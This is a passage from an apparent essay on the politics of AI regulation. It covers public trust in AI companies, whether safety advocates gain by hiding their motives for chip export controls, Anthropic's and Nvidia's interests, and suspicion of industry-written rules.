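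Pollsters have asked much more about companies and governments than about safety groups. In a Pew survey published in 2025, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it well. An accusation that companies are writing the government's rules fits both doubts. No published poll since 2025 appears to track trust in the advocacy groups, so claims that they have lost credibility with the public are guesses.

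### Does it pay to hide the real reason?

Chip export controls are the obvious example. The bills' sponsors talk about beating China, and a safety advocate could make the same argument without disclosing that they want more time or a way to verify a future treaty.

The gain from hiding a reason is the extra chance of success compared with supporting the same policy openly. The expected loss is the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage exposure would do to later campaigns. Suppose silence raises a bill's chance of passing by two percentage points, but there is a one in four chance of exposure, which would cut the chances of ten equally important later bills by one point each. The expected loss is 2.5 points, more than the two-point gain, so silence is a mistake. These numbers are only illustrative, but safety groups do expect to campaign on many bills, and lawsuits and leaks can expose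 their private messages.

People may also judge a mixed motive more harshly than an openly selfish one. In one of George Newman and Daylian Cain's experiments, published in 2014, participants read about a man who volunteered where a woman he liked worked. They judged him less moral when he volunteered at a homeless shelter than at a coffee shop, although only the shelter work helped people in need. The effect disappeared when participants considered that he could have chosen to do no good at all. An advocate whose hidden motive becomes known might recover some trust by pointing to what the policy achieved, but would have to do so while already being criticized.

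Advocates would gain very little by staying silent about their safety reasons for chip controls, because the controls' sponsors already had strong reasons to support them. Presenting the controls as a safety measure does make some Chinese researchers suspicious of AI safety in general, but Chinese researchers would probably be more suspicious if they discovered that advocates had concealed this reason. Advocates who think the controls reduce catastrophic risk do best to say so, and to say separately what they would offer China.

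Companies are in a different position because their interests are obvious. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so its support for chip controls is weak evidence that the controls make the world safer. Nvidia's opposition is also weak evidence that they don't, since the controls cost it sales. Anthropic has stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, which it says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. This shows that it was willing to give up revenue for its position, though the decision also kept its models from competitors.

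### True suspicions and effective ones

People may be right to suspect that a speaker would take a different position without an interest in the outcome, but that suspicion may not change what others do. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips to China, and few people doubt that it explains the company's lobbying. The Trump administration still approved sales of the H20 and then the H200. The suspicion did Nvidia little harm, perhaps because its chief executive had access to the president and its argument suited officials who wanted revenue.

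Sacks's 2025 accusation was weak as a claim about start-ups, and it is hard to find a law that it stopped. New York and Illinois followed California in passing laws afterwards. Congress has passed nothing, but President Trump's opposition to regulation would explain that without any suspicion of Anthropic. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the September warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". The accusation may still have given reluctant politicians a respectable reason to refuse to regulate.

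The suspicion that matters most may soon come from the left. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf takes a similar view and allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Legislators who agree with them could pass stricter rules than the companies asked for. Safety groups would then have more influence if they could show they were independent of Anthropic, which is harder for groups backed by its early investors.
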